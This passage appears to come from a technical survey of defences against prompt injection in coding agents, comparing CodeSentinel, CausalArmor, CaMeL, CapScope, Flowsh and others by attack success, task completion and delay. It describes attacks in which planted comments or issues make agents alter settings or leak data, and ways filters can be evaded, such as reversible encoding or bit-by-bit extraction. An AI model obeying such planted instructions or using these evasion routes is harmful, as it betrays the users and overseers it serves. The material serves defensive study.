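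The likelihood test examines small parts of a file because an average over the whole file would hide a short attack. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a file has 990 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 2 and ten planted tokens with a surprise of 9. The average for the whole file is 2.07, which looks normal, but the average for the planted part is 9.

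Some planted text reads naturally and would pass the likelihood test, so the influence test checks its effect instead. The influence test is slower, and CodeSentinel applies it only to a limited number of parts whose likelihood depends strongly on the surrounding code.

Cheng and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

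Here a catch is a planted part that CodeSentinel flags, a miss is one that reaches the model, and a false alarm is harmless code that CodeSentinel alters. CodeSentinel's average F1 over six families of attack was 0.80, ahead of 0.70 for the best of three earlier defences on the same test. Its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. Rearranging the formula gives the number of errors for every 100 catches:

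| F1 | Misses and false alarms together, per 100 catches |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (best family) | 22 |
| 0.80 (average) | 50 |
| 0.66 (worst family) | 103 |

The published scores for each family don't show how many of these errors are misses and how many are false alarms. If precision and recall were equal at an F1 of 0.80, CodeSentinel would catch 80 of 100 planted parts, miss 20 and wrongly alter 20 harmless ones. A filter that misses more but wrongly alters less, or the reverse, could get the same score. As with code scanners, ordinary use would produce more false alarms per catch, because real attacks are much rarer than in the test, which paired every attacked sample with a clean one.

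The scores also depend on whether similar attacks were used to set CodeSentinel's thresholds. When Cheng and colleagues left out each attack family in turn, the average score fell only slightly, to 0.76, but the scores for the two families that rely on natural-looking changes fell from 0.80 to 0.67 and from 0.77 to 0.63.

Even with these errors, cleaning reduced attack success by about two thirds or more on three commercial models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, for example, it fell from 18.3% to 5.8%. Clean code still compiled in the tests that checked this, but the share of correct programs on one standard set of programming problems fell by 6.2 percentage points. On a test of completing code in real projects, fewer of the model's answers exactly matched the original, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the changed wording.

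Changed wording could matter more for an agent that edits files than it does in a completion test. If CodeSentinel renames a function in the model's copy of the code, the agent may write a call to the new name, which doesn't exist in the project. Cheng and colleagues accept that renaming needs care, and that CodeSentinel doesn't yet fully handle long agent sessions or attacks spread over many files.

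### Cleaning only when untrusted text drives an action

The Sanitizer rewrites every tool output, although most contain no attack. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) instead waits until the agent is about to do something risky, such as writing a file, sending a message or running a program. It then estimates whether the user's request or some piece of untrusted text is driving that action.

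It does this by leaving out one piece of text at a time. The influence of a piece *X* on a proposed action is:

influence of *X* = log P(action, given all the text) − log P(action, given all the text except *X*)

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a date error described in a public issue. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Proposed action | Probability with all the text | Without the request | Without the issue | Influence of the request | Influence of the issue |
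|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date function | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Send a file to an outside server | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

The edit depends mainly on the user's request, so CausalArmor lets it go ahead. The agent would probably not send the file if the issue were missing, so CausalArmor has a language model clean the issue and then has the agent choose again. A developer can make the test stricter by setting a margin, so that it also flags text with somewhat less influence than the request. A smaller model calculates the influence, because the companies behind the leading models usually don't supply the necessary probabilities.

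CausalArmor also hides any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text. The model may have written there that it needs to follow the planted instruction, and it can act on that reasoning even after the instruction itself is gone. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

Kim and colleagues compared CausalArmor with defences that run at every step. The table gives their AgentDojo results for Gemini 3 Pro under the benchmark's standard attack.

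| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Time, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 5.1% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |
| A model that checks and cleans every tool output | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| A fixed plan, with checks and cleaning at every turn | 81.1% | 5.82 | 3.9% |

At least on this model, CausalArmor reduced task completion less and added less delay than the two constant defences. It still lowered task completion by about six percentage points, even though the attack rarely worked without it. On the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, where attacks succeeded more often, it cut attack success from 32.5% to 0.6% without reducing task completion.

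These figures depend heavily on the test used. On DoomArena, where a model writes each attack to suit the conversation and can alter the data the agent needs, attacks on an undefended Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7%, and task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

The method may suit coding agents less well than these results suggest. If a user says only "fix this issue", the issue's text should strongly influence what the agent does, so CausalArmor might flag a harmless issue. The cleaning model is given the request and the proposed action, which should help it keep the useful parts, but cleaning still makes the user wait. Kim and colleagues warn that when many steps trigger cleaning, the delay approaches that of cleaning everything.

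CausalArmor also checks only the actions on its list. It would not catch a leak through an image in a chat reply, as in GitLab Duo, because that leak needs no final tool call to send the data. It would also miss a false statement that a change is safe to merge.

### Tests with agents in a terminal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark closer to a coding agent's work. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs, installing packages and deploying software. The agent runs real shell commands inside a container and encounters planted text in places such as files, settings and terminal output. Across 19 models without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, according to a model acting as judge.

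Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on five models, using a smaller set of tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the defences, but not for estimating everyday risk.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Two general safety classifiers that block suspicious output | 43.8% and 44.0% |
| Rewriting each tool output in neutral language | 41.9% |
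| Marking each tool output as untrusted | 25.7% |
| Telling the agent to follow only the user's request, with a reminder after every step | 14.3% |

The rewriting defence resembles the Sanitizer but did poorly. For two of the five models, attacks succeeded slightly more often when it was used. The results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the Sanitizer would do better here. Differences in design could also matter. The Sanitizer is given the user's request and looks for text that conflicts with it. The INFUSE rewriter was instructed only to remove instruction-like language and to preserve all code exactly, although the text planted for a coding agent may be inside code.

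The most effective defence in the table did no cleaning, and its effect on usefulness varied greatly between models. Under attack, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Some models were tested on a different selection of tasks with the defence than without it, which may explain part of the variation.

Attack success also depends on the program around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked in their simple test program in Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models, only 22.4% worked again. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the judge missed 24 of the 60 attacks that human reviewers considered successful, so the true success rates may be higher.

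Both the Sanitizer and CodeSentinel performed worse when attackers could adapt to them. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, the Sanitizer stopped every standard attack but let through 30% of the adaptive ones.

### The cost in time and completed tasks

Each study measured the drawbacks of its defence against its own undefended agent, and the studies used different models and tasks. The table is meant to show the kinds of drawback involved, not to rank the defences.

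| Defence | Delay without an attack | Usefulness without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer (AgentDojo, GPT-4o) | 3.3 times as long | Tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1% |
| CodeSentinel (programming problems) | Described as low | Correct programs fell by 6.2 percentage points |
| CausalArmor (AgentDojo, three models) | 1.22 to 1.30 times as long | Fell by 6 to 7 percentage points on two models, rose by 3 on the third |

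Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the Sanitizer efficient because it was 2.5 times as fast under attack as CaMeL, a design that restricts what the agent can do with untrusted data. The user of an ordinary agent would still notice a task taking three times as long. Geng and colleagues report that cleaning a text of several thousand tokens adds about 1.8 seconds. That is short for a single document but adds up when an agent reads dozens of files. Cleaning can also save time under attack. *MINE* found that one type of attack made two other defences two to three times slower, in one case because the model followed the planted text and wrote long replies. The paper's own method removed the text and kept replies short.

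Lost usefulness is a bigger problem than it appears from these percentages, because most tasks involve no attack. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks, ten of which contain planted instructions. At the AgentDojo rates, the Sanitizer would prevent about six successful attacks and cause nearly 900 ordinary tasks to fail. A company might accept this if one attack could expose all its passwords, since users can retry a failed task but can't undo a leak. For an agent with access only to public code, the same filter would probably do more harm than good.

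Altering less text can reduce the loss. *ActGuard* (2026) warns that excessive cleaning can remove content the task needs. Like CausalArmor, it waits for the agent to propose an action. It then looks for the content that led the agent to choose the wrong tool or arguments, and removes only that content.

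## What an output filter cannot decide, and designs that track where data came from

CausalArmor and ActGuard both trace a proposed action back to the text that led to it, because the action itself may give no sign that anything is wrong.

### Two identical edits

Suppose a project's settings file contains the line `timeout = 30`, which stops any test that runs for more than 30 seconds. A developer asks an agent to raise the limit, and the agent changes the line to `timeout = 60`. In another session, the developer asks the agent to correct the spelling in `dates.py`. A comment planted in that file tells the agent to raise the limit, and the agent makes the same change.

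The developer requested the edit in one session and a planted instruction caused it in the other, but a filter that examines only the edit has to treat both alike. If it blocks the edit with probability *p*, it wrongly stops the developer from changing the setting with probability *p* and misses the injected edit with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A better classifier would not help, because the edit doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two sessions.

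This difficulty arises with actions that are a normal part of a coding agent's work. A filter can refuse many other harmful outputs without knowing who asked for them. For example, no ordinary request calls for an image address with an API key in it.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested injections of this ordinary kind. They planted instructions for a coding agent to run one of the project's own utilities or write to a project file, actions that could have been legitimate in some other task. The attack succeeded in 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions, and in 46 of 75 with a denylist of sensitive files and dangerous commands.

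Also giving the filter the user's request would resolve the timeout example, because correcting spelling has nothing to do with test limits. This helps less when the request is something like "fix this issue", which leaves the details to the issue's author.

### A proof about filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved a related result. They use "censorship" for any mechanism that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces everything else, for example with a refusal. Their main theorem concerns filters that permit or forbid an output because of its meaning, and it rests on four assumptions:

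1. Outputs have a maximum length.
2. The model can apply any reversible transformation of text that a user describes.
3. If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the recipient can turn back into the original, because it conveys the same content.
4. The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must permit every output or none. Suppose it permits a text *x* and forbids a text *y*. A reversible transformation can turn *y* into *x*, for instance by swapping the two. The model may therefore have produced *x* by disguising *y*, and the recipient may be able to recover *y*. By the third assumption the filter should then have forbidden *x*, but we supposed that it permits *x*. For example, if a model could answer only "red" or "blue" and the filter forbade "blue", a reader who knew that the model had swapped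 the words would learn the forbidden answer from "red".

In this proof the user wants the forbidden text, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is a third party. The result still applies to leaks, because an attacker can prepare a server that interprets what it receives. CamoLeak did this with approved image addresses, whose order revealed private text. The result applies less directly to commands because, as Glukhov and colleagues note, a program that receives transformed code must know how to reverse the transformation before running it, and an ordinary shell does not.

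For code, Glukhov and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is also hard.

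Both results describe the worst case and do not measure how often a filter fails. The second assumption also overstated what the models of 2023 could do, since they made mistakes when transforming text, but a coding agent can run a program to transform it. The main theorem does not cover filters that examine the user's input together with the output, or that inspect the model's internal state.

The theorem doesn't apply to exact filters for narrow formats, because they test a text's form instead of its meaning. A program can check with certainty that a field contains a whole number between 1 and 500. Someone who had agreed on a code with the model could still read a message in the number, but an editor that receives it will only jump to that line. Glukhov and colleagues recommend restricting outputs to a small set of approved templates, so that developers can check in advance what each one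 will make the next program do. They also show that an attacker who can make enough requests can still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, even if only two outputs are permitted.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't try to recognise a bad edit. It keeps track of where data came from and limits what a stranger's data can influence. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

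1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program containing the necessary tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an email address, and the planning model never reads it.
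4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. The labels follow the value through the program.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The Frontier Model Forum classes CaMeL as a deterministic control because the interpreter enforces the policy and no model has to detect an attack.

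For the two timeout sessions, the planning model might write these programs (simplified here):

```python
# Request: "Raise the test timeout to 60 seconds."
change_setting("timeout", 60)

# Request: "Correct the spelling in dates.py."
text = read_file("dates.py")
corrected = ask_quarantined_model("Correct the spelling.", text)
write_file("dates.py", corrected)
```

In the program for the timeout request, the number 60 comes from the developer, so the policy allows the change. The program for the spelling request contains no call that changes a setting. The quarantined model may follow the planted comment, but it can only return different text, so the timeout stays at 30.

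The comment can still affect what the program writes to `dates.py`. The label on `corrected` lists that file as a source, so a policy could allow the text to be written back to the file but not sent to an outside server. The label would not show that the quarantined model had changed a line of code as well as the spelling.

A third request is harder: "Use the timeout recommended in this issue." The plan has to change the setting to a number that a stranger chose. A policy that keeps untrusted values out of settings would block the developer's request, but allowing them would let the issue's author pick the number. The policy could accept only numbers within a sensible range, but somebody has to choose that range for each setting.

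Attackers can also exploit choices within the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering, in which false information sends a program down a branch that is valid but wrong for the situation. A coding plan that merges a change "if the review found no problems" would have the same weakness.

The labels matter because separating the models protects only the choice of actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system without labels, in which an injected email makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply. Sending the reply was already part of the plan, so the notes are sent too. Labels can stop this, but only if they are kept at every handover. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent passes injected text to another agent, whose planning model reads it as part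 of a trusted request. Coding agents that delegate work to other agents would need to pass on the labels too.

### What CaMeL costs

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an undefended agent, but task completion fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing time, they let CaMeL retry a failed plan only three times instead of ten, and they cite a completion rate of about 35% from the original CaMeL paper. Even at that rate, the agent would lose more than two fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A more capable planning model would probably lose fewer, since the planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data.

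AgentDojo's standard attacks are easy to recognise, so testing on them can make a filter look more effective than it is. This matters less for CaMeL, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

CaMeL applies its policy to each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan with a forbidden last step may run for a long time before failing. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid some of this waste by adding a check of the whole plan before it starts. If the check fails, the planning model receives an example of what would go wrong and can repair the plan. The check covers more paths than the program would take, so it can reject some safe plans.

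### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one way to apply a general principle stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025): once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
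|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
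| Dual LLM | A planning model handles placeholders for text that only a quarantined model reads | The text behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once the model has chosen an action | The choice of action |

The action selector is the safest pattern in the table and the least flexible. It can send a customer to the right settings page, but it can't read an error message and try something else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns.

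Their paper also covers a coding agent that reads online documentation and installs packages. Users asked to confirm its actions can miss subtle attacks, such as an added line of code that prompts the user to install a malicious package later. Allowing only trusted documentation and code is safer but makes the agent much less useful. Their safest option is a Dual LLM design in which the quarantined model converts third-party documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent then loses the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on.

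### Structured outputs between steps

That list of functions is a structured output. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to use structured outputs between an agent's steps, with required field names and fixed sets of choices, because attackers can pass instructions through free text. OpenAI says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, worked out a strict version for an agent that fixes bugs. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and may pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Its message looks something like this:

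```json
{
  "bug_category": "off-by-one bug",
  "fix_scope": "small localized fix",
  "code_regions": [
    {"file_index": 12, "role": "suspected source",
     "start_line": 40, "end_line": 46}
  ]
}
```

The message identifies the file by number, and ordinary software looks up the name. A planning agent that has not read the report uses the message to write three possible plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, then returns the number of the best plan. An attacker who controlled the judge could make it pick the worst of the three plans but could not make it write a fourth. Another agent carries out the chosen plan.

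An attacker could still send this agent to the wrong part of the code. Jacob and colleagues treat that as misinformation rather than prompt injection, because the attacker hasn't given the agent a new task. The user may get a useless fix, but the attacker's file won't end up in the project.

### Why coding is a hard case

A coding agent seldom knows at the start which steps it will need. It runs a test, reads the error, forms a theory, opens another file and tries again. A plan written from the request alone can't include a step that the agent would only think of after reading the error. The agent also has to work from the bug report, which may be untrusted, because nothing else describes the task.

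Hu and colleagues tested an acting agent that received nothing from the bug report. It solved none of 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. In their own design, Twin Agent, an "explore" agent reads the report and sends hints of up to 100 characters to a "safe" agent, which does the work. A detector checks each hint for injected instructions.

The table compares this with the structured design from Jacob and colleagues, who used 180 tasks from the same collection. Both studies used GPT-5.2 and planted their attacks in the bug report.

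| What the acting agent receives from the report | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

Short hints seem to remove the trade-off, but they offer no guarantee, because they rely on a persuasive injection being hard to fit into so little space. When Hu and colleagues attacked the design with hints optimised for the purpose, 11 of 232 attempts succeeded. Longer hints helped the agent solve more tasks but also made attacks easier. The design costs about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

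In both designs, the acting agent still reads the project's files directly, so the separation would not stop an instruction planted in a source comment, like those Legit Security used against GitLab Duo.

### Fixing an agent's permissions in advance

CapScope, from Bouras and colleagues, lets the agent read everything but limits its actions beforehand. A model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions. In the spelling example, the list would probably allow changes to `dates.py` but not to the settings file, so the attack in the planted comment would fail.

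In the CapScope tests, attacks succeeded in 33 of 75 runs when one list of permissions covered the whole task. Fixing a bug requires permission to edit source code, and an injection could use the same permission. CapScope divides the work between several agents and gives each one only the permissions it needs, so the agent that runs the tests can't edit the code, even if the test output contains instructions to do so. This reduced successful attacks to 3 of 75 runs, all through the project's rules file.

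The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope's restrictions and 72 without them. However, the average time rose from 145 to 316 seconds with the restrictions, partly because the agents kept retrying actions that CapScope had refused. The test used only five small Python projects and one model. A large change to unfamiliar code would be harder to predict from file names, and CapScope doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs.

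### Labels for shell commands

CaMeL can label values because its interpreter runs every step of the plan. A shell command is harder to follow, since it may open hundreds of files and start other programs. Flowsh, from Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, runs each command in a sandbox and observes which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It then labels everything the command produces:

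label of the output = agent's label + labels of the files opened + labels of the servers contacted

The plus sign here means that the output takes the strictest label among its inputs. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted, and one confidential input makes it confidential. Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they last from one session to the next.

Flowsh holds back a command's file changes until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows them. Otherwise, it shows the user which protected files the command would change and asks for approval. It checks network requests before sending them, since it can't undo them.

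In the tests, an attacker took complete control of the model's output as soon as the model had read the planted text. None of the 40 attacks succeeded, even with nobody available to approve or refuse actions. All 51 attacks succeeded in an unrestricted sandbox. A sandbox modelled on Claude Code's settings stopped 36 of 39. The other three wrote a task file for the editor to run, much like Pillar's attack on Antigravity.

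On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks for agents, an agent using GPT-6.2 Sol completed 67.8% of its runs with Flowsh and 77.5% in the unrestricted sandbox. Flowsh asked for approval 0.4 times per completed task, whereas asking about every action that the unrestricted sandbox could not guarantee to be safe would have taken 9.7 requests. Flowsh did worst on office and research tasks that combined untrusted text with confidential data. The agent completed 21 of 27 such runs when it could ask for approval, but only 6 of 27 when it could not. A developer who asks an agent to fix a public issue in private code also combines untrusted text with confidential data.

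In the timeout example, the outcome depends heavily on the policy. The policy that Kim and colleagues tested protects only sensitive files, such as Git hooks, and lets untrusted text influence most other files in the task folder, because an agent could hardly work otherwise. The planted comment could therefore still change the timeout unless the developer had added the settings file to the protected list. With that protection, Flowsh would ask before applying the change. It would also ask about a change the developer had requested if the agent had read an untrusted file first, because the label records what may have influenced the agent, not what the developer wanted.

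The approval tests used a simulated user who refused every attack and approved everything else. Real people are far less reliable, as Anthropic's experiment with approval requests showed. Flowsh asks much less often and names the files or servers affected, which should make the decision easier. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether people decide better with that information.
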